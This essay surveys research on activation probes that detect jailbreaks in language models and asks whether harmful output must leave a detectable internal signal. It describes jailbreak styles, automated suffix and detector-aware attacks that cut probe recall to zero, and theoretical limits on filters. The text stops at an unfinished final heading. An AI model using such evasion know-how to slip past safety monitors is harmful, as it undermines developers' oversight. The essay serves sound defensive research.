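# Natural and optimised jailbreaks, and whether harm must show in a model's activations

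## The claim that harmful output must show in activations

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers can look for jailbreaks in the model's input and output text, and also in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A small classifier can use these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful. Such classifiers are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the ones Google runs on its Gemini models, and Anthropic reports in *next generation constitutional classifiers* that it ran one for a month on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

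Some researchers have argued not only that these classifiers are useful, but that a model cannot write harmful output without passing through an internal state that reveals the harm, whatever the attacker typed. This is the necessity claim. Other researchers have since used automated search to find inputs that produce harmful output while the classifier scores the activations as harmless. Defenders of the claim can reply that they meant it only for natural jailbreaks, which people write by hand in ordinary language. Whether that reply holds depends on details of how the classifiers work.

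### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for the token at position *t* and layer *l* as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t).$$

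Each layer adds two terms to the old vector. The attention term brings in information from the tokens up to and including position *t*, and the MLP term, computed by a small neural network, transforms what is already at that position. The running totals $h_t^l$ are the activations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 vectors before the model generates any output.

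A classifier's results depend on which layer and token position it reads. *NeuroBreak* (2025) fitted a separate classifier to each layer of a model and found that accuracy at telling harmful text from harmless rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. In a chat model's input, the software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the user's last word clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last of these tokens clustered mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

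The claim that "harm shows in the activations" is incomplete unless it specifies a layer and a token. A classifier that finds nothing at one layer does not rule out a signal at another. Earlier work also tended to conflate harm and refusal, as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) points out, but in a jailbreak, by definition, the request is harmful and the model does not refuse.

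### How a probe works

The commonest detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as "harmful". Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

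To train one, a developer collects texts with known labels, runs the language model over them, stores the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. The language model does not change. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

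The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues got their harmfulness direction this way. The refusal direction is computed in the same way from requests that the model refuses and requests that it accepts.

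Classifying a text requires a single number, so the designer has to combine the scores of its many tokens. Averaging over the whole text is easy but works badly on long inputs, where the scores of harmless tokens outweigh those of a short dangerous passage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead took the highest value of a moving average. Kramár and colleagues met the same problem with Gemini and built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window. They also tested probes that replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

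Designers must also decide whether to read the prompt or the reply. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tried both, using one set of probes that read only the last token of the prompt and another that read every token of the model's answer. The second set is closer to the necessity claim, because that claim concerns output. A model could in principle read a cleverly worded request without computing anything recognisably harmful, but still have to compute something recognisably harmful once it starts to answer.

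Much of the commercial interest in probes is due to their low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as a full Gemini 2.5 Flash model prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price.

### Thresholds, and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

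A probe gives a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system steps in. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers instead of 4,096, and a probe has weights (2, −1) and constant −1. A prompt with activation (1.5, 0.5) gets 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the squashing function turns into 0.82. Whether that is high enough for the system to step in depends on the scores harmless prompts get.

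Suppose the developer runs 1,000 harmless prompts and ten score above 0.70. A threshold of 0.70 then wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If 180 of 200 harmful prompts also score above 0.70, the probe's recall at 1% false positives is 90%. Now suppose the developer finds that false positive rate too high and raises the threshold to 0.93, which only one harmless prompt exceeds. If 120 of the harmful prompts exceed it, recall at 0.1% false positives is 60%, and the probe no longer flags the prompt that scored 0.82.

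Bailey and colleagues use recall at 1% false positives as their main measure because a chatbot should not refuse harmless requests too often. Even 1% is too high for deployment. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a probe with 90% recall at that setting catches 90 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of their larger classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. In their final system, conversations flagged by the probe go to a check that uses more compute before anyone gets a refusal.

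Recall depends on what the testers count as a positive. One detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that yielded harmful output, at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. A recall of zero at that false-positive rate means only that the harmful cases score no higher than the top 1% of harmless ones on the probe tested. A different probe fitted to the same activations might still separate them.

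### What the jailbreaks look like

In a role-play jailbreak, the user sets up a fiction or game whose rules oblige the model to comply. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gives a mild example in which the user declares himself king and the model must satisfy his requests. In a persuasion jailbreak, the user argues for compliance by citing an authority, pleading an emergency, or threatening to sue the company. A template is prepared text into which a user inserts any request. All of these are written in ordinary language, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes that ordinary users write role-play prompts without any access to the model's internals.

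Other jailbreaks take a whole conversation. The user starts with something innocuous and gradually steers toward a harmful request, so that each message looks harmless on its own. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites a success rate above 70% for Crescendo, the best-known method of this type. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) avoids comparing published success rates for such attacks because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits and judges, and this seems right.

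Optimised jailbreaks are produced by an automated search that scores candidates and keeps the best. The most familiar kind is a harmful request followed by a suffix, a string of tokens that usually reads as gibberish. The standard example is the GCG suffix, named after the search method. *DoubtProbe* (2026) observes that some optimised jailbreaks are highly artificial while others stay fairly fluent. PAIR and TAP, two attacks in common test sets, use one language model to draft and revise prompts aimed at another. The resulting prompts are in readable English and could pass for natural jailbreaks.

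Embedding-space attacks alter the vectors fed into the model's first layer, and the altered vectors need not correspond to any text. They require a copy of the model, so nobody can carry them out through a chat window.

Jailbreaks of all these kinds also differ in what the attacker was aiming for. Most are meant only to produce harmful output, but a detector-aware jailbreak is also selected to keep a detector's score low. Detector-aware jailbreaks usually come from automated searches, though a patient person who could see a probe's scores might find one by trial and error.

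### The claim as its proponents put it

The clearest early statement of this claim comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that the internal states behind harmful answers become incoherent and the answer breaks off. They justify it by saying that the representation (a pattern in the activations) a model uses to generate a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". On their account, a defender therefore only has to cover a well-defined set of outputs, rather than list the inputs that might cause trouble.

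The alternative at the time was adversarial training, which means training a model on examples of a particular attack until it resists them. Zou and colleagues compared an ordinary version of the open model Mistral 7B with one adversarially trained against GCG suffixes. GCG's success rate was 88.7% on the ordinary model and 7.8% on the trained one, but TAP's was 85.8% and 68.7%. The trained model also scored lower on a test of general conversation, at 6.0 against 7.6. A developer who relies on this method loses some performance with each defence and still has to respond to the next attack. If every attack has to lead to the same internal state, guarding that state defends against all of them, including attacks not yet invented.

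They also argue that an attack on a language model has to keep working through every token of a long answer, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to flip only one decision. Each token is another chance to interrupt the attack, so their harmfulness probe checked every token of the reply and halted the answer at the first one it flagged.

The argument has two steps. The first, that harmful output depends on activations, is hardly in dispute, since the model computes its output from them. The second, that the relevant pattern is the same whichever attack produced it, is a substantial empirical claim. Zou and colleagues give it as a premise, supported indirectly by how well circuit breaking held up against attacks not used in training. They were more cautious about probes. They wrote that probing in general "can be easily thwarted by adversarial attacks", and they tested theirs only against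 attackers who did not know it was there. They also limited the approach to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. The second limit excludes a good deal, including many cyberattack requests, which Kramár and colleagues found hard to identify as harmful because they look so much like the ordinary requests of people defending their own systems.

Later writers have stated the claim at different strengths. Anthropic says an attacker can trick the model's final output, but that its internal representations are "much harder to manipulate". *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the middle layers still respond strongly to harmful content after a jailbreak has got past the refusal. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) goes furthest and calls the signal in the activations "structurally inaccessible to the adversary". That cannot be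 literally true. A user can't write to the activations directly, but the model computes them from the user's text, so the user influences every one of them. The open question is how much control that influence gives. "Harm must show" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the activations contain information about the harm, that the model itself judges the content harmful, or that a single detector can catch it.

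### One region or many

Bailey and colleagues describe the disagreement in geometric terms, as a question of whether an attacker facing a probe can get harmful output while keeping the activations looking harmless.

Optimised jailbreaks might not be able to evade a linear probe. Suppose a model can produce harmful output only when its activations lie far enough along a single harmfulness direction. Then a probe that has found this direction will catch every input that produces harmful output, however long an attacker searches.

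On the other picture, many separate regions of activation space lead to harmful output. A probe's harmful training examples come only from the regions that known harmful text occupies. The toy probe with weights (2, −1) and constant −1 gives an activation of (−1, 3) a total of −2 − 3 − 1 = −6, a score of about 0.002. If the later layers of the model can turn that activation into the same dangerous answer as (1.5, 0.5), the probe will confidently classify it as harmless. Nothing went wrong in training, but the probe never had an example from that region.

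The two sides disagree about whether a defence that covers harmful outputs can also cover the representations that produce them. The set of harmful outputs may be well defined, as Zou and colleagues say, while the internal routes to any one of them are numerous. Bailey and colleagues say the key assumption of the approach is that there is a "compactly describable set" of harmful representations for a detector to recognise. In an intermediate case, where harmful representations fall into, say, five regions, a defender could collect examples from each and have a complete detector after a few rounds of retraining, but with a vast number of regions, retraining would never cover them all.

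Probes trained without any jailbreaks usually caught at least 90% of successful ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, as the one-region picture predicts. But detector-aware attacks often cut recall from 100% to zero while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked, which is evidence against that picture.

### The reply that the claim was about natural jailbreaks

One could defend the claim by accepting the second result but denying that it counts. The inputs that evaded the probes came from a search guided by the probes' own scores. People do not write that way, and most of those inputs would never turn up in a conversation. On this view, the necessity claim still holds for natural jailbreaks, and the optimised ones show only how a neural network responds to strange vectors.

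Zou and colleagues had already moved some way in this direction. In a note to their main results table, they call the embedding-space attack "an unrealistically strong threat model" for language models. It was the only attack in the table that still worked on their most heavily protected model, with a 7.9% success rate. Elsewhere in the paper, they present embedding-space attacks as stand-ins for the worst an attacker could do, and count the model's resistance to them as evidence for the method. If that resistance supports the claim, the attack's success must count against it, at least a little.

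Bailey and colleagues answer that the threat is realistic for anyone who has a copy of the model, and anyone can get a copy of an openly released one. They also lowered recall with inputs made of real text, though by less. In any case, the natural-jailbreak reply concedes more than the note in the table, which concerns who could mount an attack, because it narrows the original claim from "any attack" to attacks of a certain style. Zou and colleagues tested GCG suffixes, which are not natural, and counted them among the attacks their method handled.

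A narrower claim about natural jailbreaks can still be true and useful, provided there is a reason to exclude optimised jailbreaks other than that they supply the counterexamples. One possible reason is that ordinary language forces a model through its usual states in a way that optimised inputs do not. Fluent optimised prompts would be difficult cases for this idea, as would prompts from a human attacker who can see the probe's output.

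It is also unclear how far the optimised results refute the claim. They might show that harmful output needs no recognisable internal sign, or only that these probes, trained on that data, missed the signs that were there. In the conference version of their paper, Bailey and colleagues (2026) call their results "nuanced" and report that some probe designs held up better than others, which would be odd if the activations had nothing left to detect. They also conclude that a better design reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

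## What can be settled by argument alone

Some of the dispute about the necessity claim can be settled without experiments. Whether one missed jailbreak refutes the claim is a question of logic, and whether a model's activations contain its reply depends only on how such models work. One version of the claim is true almost by construction, so it is of little use to a defender.

### Three versions and their quantifiers

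Here $x$ is an input to one particular model, $a(x)$ is all the activations the model computes while it reads $x$ and writes its reply, and $H(x)$ is the statement that the reply is harmful. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so $x$ also includes those random choices, which means each $x$ has exactly one reply.

The information version is that the activations contain enough to work out whether the reply is harmful:

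$$\exists f\ \forall x:\quad f(a(x)) = H(x).$$

Some function $f$ of the activations correctly classifies the reply to every input as harmful or not, unless two inputs lead to identical activations and only one of the replies is harmful. The function can be of any complexity, and nobody has to be able to find it.

The common-detector version is

$$\exists D \in \mathcal{D}\ \forall x:\quad H(x) \Rightarrow D(a(x)) = 1,$$

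where $D(a(x)) = 1$ means that the detector flags the case, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of detectors that a developer could actually build, each of which flags at most 1% of harmless cases. Without the limit on false alarms this would be trivial, since a detector that flags everything catches every harmful output. The quantifiers stand in the same order as in the information version. What differs is the stock of permitted detectors, which shrinks from every possible function to, say, the linear probes on one layer.

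The judgement version does not mention detectors:

$$\forall x:\quad H(x) \Rightarrow V(x).$$

Here $V(x)$ means that the model itself represents the request or the reply as harmful. Nobody can test this without first deciding what counts as representing. A probe that predicts the label "harmful" may have learned to recognise the topic rather than the model's judgement that it is harmful. A reasonable extra condition is that changing the internal state would change what the model does next, for example whether it refuses.

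The common-detector version roughly implies the information version, since a detector that catches every harmful reply with few false alarms must be using information in the activations. The information version does not imply the common-detector version. Neither the judgement version nor the common-detector version implies the other. A model might represent harm in one way for poisons and in another for fraud, so that no simple probe covers both. A common detector might also exist without the model judging anything harmful, if all harmful replies happened to share some other feature, such as mentioning one of a few dozen substances.

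### What one missed jailbreak refutes

Compare two statements about a building: "one master key opens every door" and "every door has a key that opens it". The common-detector version is of the master-key kind. Defenders sometimes retreat to the other kind, on which some detector or other catches each harmful output:

$$\forall x:\quad H(x) \Rightarrow \exists D \in \mathcal{D}:\ D(a(x)) = 1.$$

The master-key claim is false if every detector misses some jailbreak, even if each misses a different one. Suppose there are only two detectors, A and B, and two jailbreaks. If A misses only the first jailbreak and B misses only the second, neither detector is a master key, but each jailbreak is still caught by one of them. To refute the weaker statement, an attacker needs a single jailbreak that both miss.

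The weaker statement, that some probe catches a given jailbreak, means almost nothing, because nearly any input, harmless ones included, has a linear probe that flags it with few false alarms. Suppose harmless activations form a bell-shaped cloud that spreads independently in 4,096 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical point in the cloud lies about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the centre. Along the line from the centre through that point, the rest of the cloud has a standard deviation of 1, so a linear probe with its threshold at 60 flags the chosen point and practically nothing else. Real activations do not spread so evenly, but even with ten independent directions the typical distance is about 3.2, and fewer than one harmless case in a thousand lies that far out along a given line.

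Whether a developer needs one detector that catches every jailbreak, or only some detector for each jailbreak, depends on who moves first. A developer who has to deploy a detector before attackers choose their inputs needs one that catches every jailbreak. If the developer can train a new probe after seeing the jailbreak, a separate detector for each is enough, but by then the model has already given the harmful reply. Training a probe on examples of an optimised jailbreak and showing that it catches that jailbreak establishes only the weaker claim, that some detector exists for that jailbreak. To support the stronger claim, the same probe must also catch the attacker's next attempt.

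The same argument applies to several detectors run together, because the rule "flag if any of them does" is itself a single detector. If five probes each flag 0.2% of harmless cases, the combined detector flags at most 1%. Claiming that at least one probe will always fire on a harmful case therefore means claiming that a single detector catches every harmful case, and an attacker has to look for an input that all five miss.

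The optimised jailbreaks that evaded the probes of Bailey and colleagues therefore show that those probes are not universal. To refute the common-detector version outright, someone would have to show that every permitted detector misses something, and no experiment can test every linear probe, let alone every small neural network. Researchers can retrain a probe on what it missed and attack it again. If the retrained probes keep failing, a detector that misses nothing becomes less likely but is not ruled out.

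### Why the information version is nearly trivial

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. The model converts each input token to a vector using a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the table has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. If no two rows are identical, the vector entering the first layer identifies the token, so anyone with the table can recover the reply by matching the vector at each position to its row. The possible exception is the last token, usually an end marker, because the model may stop before processing it as input.

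Probes normally read a middle or late layer, where the vectors have mixed with those of other tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the usual kind of model loses none of the text in this process. With probability one, any two different prompts give different final-layer vectors at the last token, which makes the map from prompts to these vectors injective.

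The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. It follows that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. Apart from negligible exceptions, a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot map a region with volume to one without volume, so the probability is still zero after any finite number of steps.

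The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that the training steps are of ordinary size, and that the functions inside the network are analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked that last condition for the functions modern language models use. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two words the same row in the table. The proof also doesn't cover rounding, because rounding is not smooth. To look for collisions in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, against a collision threshold of 0.000001.

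A last-token vector stored at finite precision can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. If a computer stores each of the vector's 4,096 numbers in 16 bits, the vector has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so the vector has room for at most about 3,900 tokens. Some longer prompts must therefore share exactly the same last-token vector, though nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance. The theorem concerns ideal real numbers, so this limit does not apply to it. The limit also stops mattering for a detector that reads every position, since each token has its own vector.

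Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered text in practice. Their algorithm works from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on the tokens found so far plus each candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate whose vector matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, an early open model, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the vectors at all positions and a copy of the model. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise says that the hidden states determine a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

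If a reader could recognise the harm from the conversation alone, the function $f$ that the information version requires exists. It decodes the text from the activations and then classifies the text, and it gives the right answer on every input, natural or optimised. But a detector built this way misses whatever its text classifier misses, so it has no advantage over running that classifier directly on the text.

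For the same reason, a probe's failure is never evidence against the information version. Nikolaou and colleagues draw this conclusion about probes in general: "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing." When a jailbreak evades a probe, a defender can correctly reply that the signal must still be somewhere in the activations, but this doesn't show whether a detector can find it.

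### Information that a limited detector can use

Researchers who study grammar in language models ran into this problem several years earlier. They trained probes to predict, for instance, whether a word was a noun or a verb, and took success as a sign that the model had learned grammar. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected with a short proof. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R(S)$ the model's activations for it, and $T$ the property in question. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about $T$, so $I(T;S) \geq I(T;R(S))$. If different sentences always give different activations, the processing is reversible and cannot lose any either, so

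$$I(T;S) = I(T;R(S)).$$

Activations thus contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, which they called a mild assumption, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something close to it for the kind of model that now writes text. On this account, we would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. The same argument applies to a probe for "is harmful" as to one for "is a verb".

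Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far this ideal quantity can be from a measured one. They tested BERT, an earlier language model from Google, on parts of speech in eleven languages, and estimated how much its activations added to word vectors that ignore context. In theory this difference cannot be negative, but their estimate was below zero in six of the languages because the probes learned from a finite amount of data. They concluded that researchers should ask how easy information is to extract instead of whether it is present, though they did not try to define ease of extraction.

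Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes. Measure how well the best member of the family predicts $Y$ without seeing $X$, and how well the best member predicts it with $X$. The usable information is the improvement:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

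where each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the smallest average penalty that a predictor in the family can achieve. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues' example is a stack of intercepted enemy messages in cipher. By the ordinary measure the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To a reader without that power they are worth nearly nothing, and decrypting them creates usable information.

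Suppose an activation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a text is harmful exactly when the two numbers agree. The pair determines the label, so it carries one full bit of information about it. A linear probe can get none of that information, because whichever weights it uses, its mistakes on some combinations cancel its successes on others, and it does best by always answering 0.5. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers together, a linear probe on that layer gets the whole bit, even though no new information entered the model between the two layers. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise describes such features as making existing information more usable.

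Activations can offer something that text does not because the model has already computed results from the text, which makes some of its information easier to use. This is consistent with the Gemini probes needing little compute. Whether activations help detect harm depends on which results the model computed. A model that works out the chemistry in a request has made information about chemistry usable, but the theory does not guarantee that it has done the same for information about whether answering would be wrong.

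### Content and verdict

To write instructions, a model has to represent how the thing is done. If the correct third step is to heat a mixture to a certain temperature, some pattern in the activations must make that temperature more likely than others when the model reaches the number. This information is the content of the instructions. The model can get every token right without also representing that the instructions are dangerous or that a decent person would not share them, which are judgements about the content.

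A model that writes a recipe for satay sauce must represent peanuts in some form, or it would not write the word at the right moment. It may well also represent that peanuts can kill some people, since its training text often mentions peanuts and allergies together, but it does not have to, because the recipe would be the same either way.

Zou and colleagues argue that harmful output depends on internal states, which is sound as a claim about the output's content. To conclude that harm leaves a detectable sign, we also need a link between representing that content and representing it as harmful. There are reasons to expect one. People who write about dangerous things often add warnings, so tracking danger helps a model predict their text. Safety training also rewards a model for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so representing harm helps it decide whether to refuse. But in a jailbreak,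 the model did not refuse. Either it did not represent the harm, or it did and this did not affect its behaviour, and argument alone cannot settle which.

A defender could detect only the content. This works when the content is harmful regardless of who asks or why. Zou and colleagues largely meet this condition by restricting their method to content a model should never produce. Under that restriction, a detector that recognises the content doesn't need the model to judge whether it is harmful. Other content also appears in harmless settings. A lecture for hospital staff on how a poison acts shares much of its content with advice to a poisoner, and a detector of that shared content has to flag both or neither.

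A model also produces content piece by piece. At the third step of a procedure, it needs to represent enough to write that step. It can read and use the earlier steps, but it doesn't have to represent the whole procedure as a single pattern at any one token. A content detector may therefore have to combine small signals from many positions, each of which would be unremarkable in another text.

### When a linear detector is tied to the output

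A probe may also pick up a feature that goes along with harmful content in ordinary text but plays no part in producing it. The difference is easiest to see in a toy model with an activation of three numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and an output of two numbers, which might be the scores of two candidate next words. Near a given activation, a small change $\Delta h$ changes the output by about $J\,\Delta h$, where $J$ is a matrix with one row for each output number. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it ignores the curvature of the network. Let

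$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row makes the first output number equal to $h_1 + h_3$, and the bottom row makes the second equal to $h_2 + h_3$. Adding $n = (-1, -1, 1)$ to the activation lowers $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 1 and raises $h_3$ by 1, so both sums stay the same. Adding any multiple of $n$ also leaves the output unchanged.

The point $h = (2, 1, 1)$ gives the output (3, 2). Adding $n$ once leads to (1, 0, 2), and adding it again leads to (0, −1, 3). The output is (3, 2) at all three points, so if it is harmful at one, it is equally harmful at the others. We can now compare the scores $w \cdot h$ of three linear detectors at these points.

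| Detector weights $w$ | Score at (2, 1, 1) | Score at (1, 0, 2) | Score at (0, −1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3), tied | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1, 1, −1), untied | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| (1, 0, 0), partly tied | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights (2, 1, 3) are twice the top row of $J$ plus the bottom row. All sums of multiples of the rows form the row space of $J$, and any detector with weights in that space is tied to the output. If $w$ is a combination of the rows, then $w \cdot \Delta h$ is the same combination of the output changes, which is zero when the output does not change. The converse also holds. The row space consists of exactly those vectors that are perpendicular to every silent direction like $n$, so a detector with weights outside it has some silent direction along which its score changes.

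The untied detector points along a silent direction, and its score falls from 2 to −4 while the model writes the same thing. The partly tied detector (1, 0, 0) is the sum of (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which lies in the row space, and (1/3, 1/3, −1/3), which does not. The first part contributes 4/3 to the score for all three activations, while the second contributes 2/3, −1/3 and −4/3, so the total falls from 2 to 1 to 0. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector flags only the first activation. A partial tie protects a developer only if inputs cannot push the activation far in the silent direction.

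All three detectors could look equally good in training. If ordinary harmful text always happens to have a high value of $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, the untied detector will catch ordinary jailbreaks as reliably as the tied one, and a developer who looks only at recall will see no difference. But the correlation between that feature and harm is a regularity of the training text, and an unusual input can break it.

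The tied detector can still miss harmful outputs, because its score is twice the first output number plus the second, which makes it a linear classifier of outputs. If the output (0, 3) is another way of giving the same dangerous answer as (3, 2), it scores 3 instead of 8, and the detector misses it at a threshold of 5. An attacker cannot lower the score while keeping the output fixed, but can look for a different output that does the same harm.

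The toy example is unrealistic in one respect. A real model scores about 128,000 possible next tokens, far more than the 4,096 numbers in the activation, so there may be no direction that leaves every score exactly unchanged. Suppose we add a third row to $J$, (0.01, 0.01, −0.01). The untied detector is now 100 times the new row, so strictly speaking it is tied. But one step along $n$ still takes the detector's score from 2 to −1, and the only change in the output is a drop of 0.03 in the third number, which would rarely alter the choice of token. The useful question about a real probe is how much the output has to change for each unit of change in the probe's score. The row-space condition tests only the extreme case, whether that amount can be zero.

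An attacker also does not choose $h$ freely, and perhaps no text produces (0, −1, 3). The defence that appeals to natural jailbreaks depends on which activations inputs can produce, and algebra cannot determine that.

### What theory says about universal detectors

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Classifiers that resist such changes are hard to build, so many researchers tried to build classifiers that can refuse to answer when an input looks tampered with. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this is not much easier. If a detector handles all changes up to distance $\epsilon$, one can turn it into a classifier that handles all changes up to $\epsilon/2$, without new training data.

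To illustrate the construction, let inputs be points on a line, with the original image at 0 and $\epsilon = 8$. The attacker moves the image to 3, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches everything within $\epsilon/2 = 4$ of the tampered image, from −1 to 7, for a point that the detector classifies. It must find one, because the range includes the original, which the detector classifies. Suppose it finds 5. That point is within 8 of the original, where the detector is assumed to either reject an input or classify it correctly. The detector did not reject 5, so its classification is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, so the reduction does not yield a usable classifier.

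Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors, working out how good a classifier each claim implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far better than any known. One paper claimed 75% accuracy for its detector at a distance where the implied classifier would have reached 75%, against 30% for the best existing classifier. He mainly blamed the testing, since most of these detectors had faced only fixed attacks, not attacks designed with the detector in mind.

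Little of the theorem carries over to activations and jailbreaks. It needs a measure of distance between inputs, and its proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It also needs an original input whose correct label stays the same throughout the surrounding region. A jailbreak has no such original, since the attacker can write any text, and changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. A harm probe also has no easier task than classification to fall back on, because flagging harm is the classification. The theorem comes closest to applying where an attacker alters a model's vectors within a fixed distance. The check on testing does carry over, as the probes that Zou and colleagues and others tested only against attackers unaware of them are in the same position as Tramèr's 12.

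In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on filters that read a prompt and decide whether to pass it on to a language model. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are sealed messages that are quick to make but take anyone but their maker a fixed, long stretch of computation to open. If such puzzles exist and the filter runs significantly faster than the model, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that the filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones, because only the model has time to open the puzzle.

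Two further theorems cover filters that may run for much longer, up to any polynomial amount of time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or a published key. Another covers filters on the model's output, even if they are more powerful than the model. In that theorem, whether a reply is harmful depends on an oracle, which represents the consequences in the world and which neither the model nor the filter can consult.

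All of these are statements that filtering fails for at least one model. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that once looked contrived have later appeared in real systems. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that let thieves take more than 60 million dollars in 2016. The analogy is fair as a warning, but it does not show that any ordinarily trained model resembles the constructed ones.

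The theorems do not cover activation detectors. The main result assumes a filter with too little computing power to keep up with the model, whereas a probe reads the model's own computation. In the construction, the model solves the puzzle that hides the harmful request and then acts on the request, so the request is unencrypted at some stage of the computation. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the model has made the information usable. In the theorem about output filters, too, the model has the harmful message before hiding it in its reply. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's internals, and the theorems if anything give a reason to look inside. They do not guarantee that a linear probe at one layer would find anything there, and someone designing a model to evade detection might scramble its internal states too.

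Activation detectors do inherit one kind of limit. A model computes its activations from text, so the model and a detector that reads its activations together form an algorithm that reads text. If no algorithm can do a task from the text, no detector can do it from the activations. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies a classical result of this sort, Rice's theorem, to models that write code. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So if "harmful" means that the code will do something harmful when it runs, no detector is right about every program. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but checking what a real program does is also hard, a familiar problem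 for makers of antivirus software. This limit rules out perfect detection, but not a detector that catches 99.9% of the malicious code people actually ask for.

### Harm outside the text

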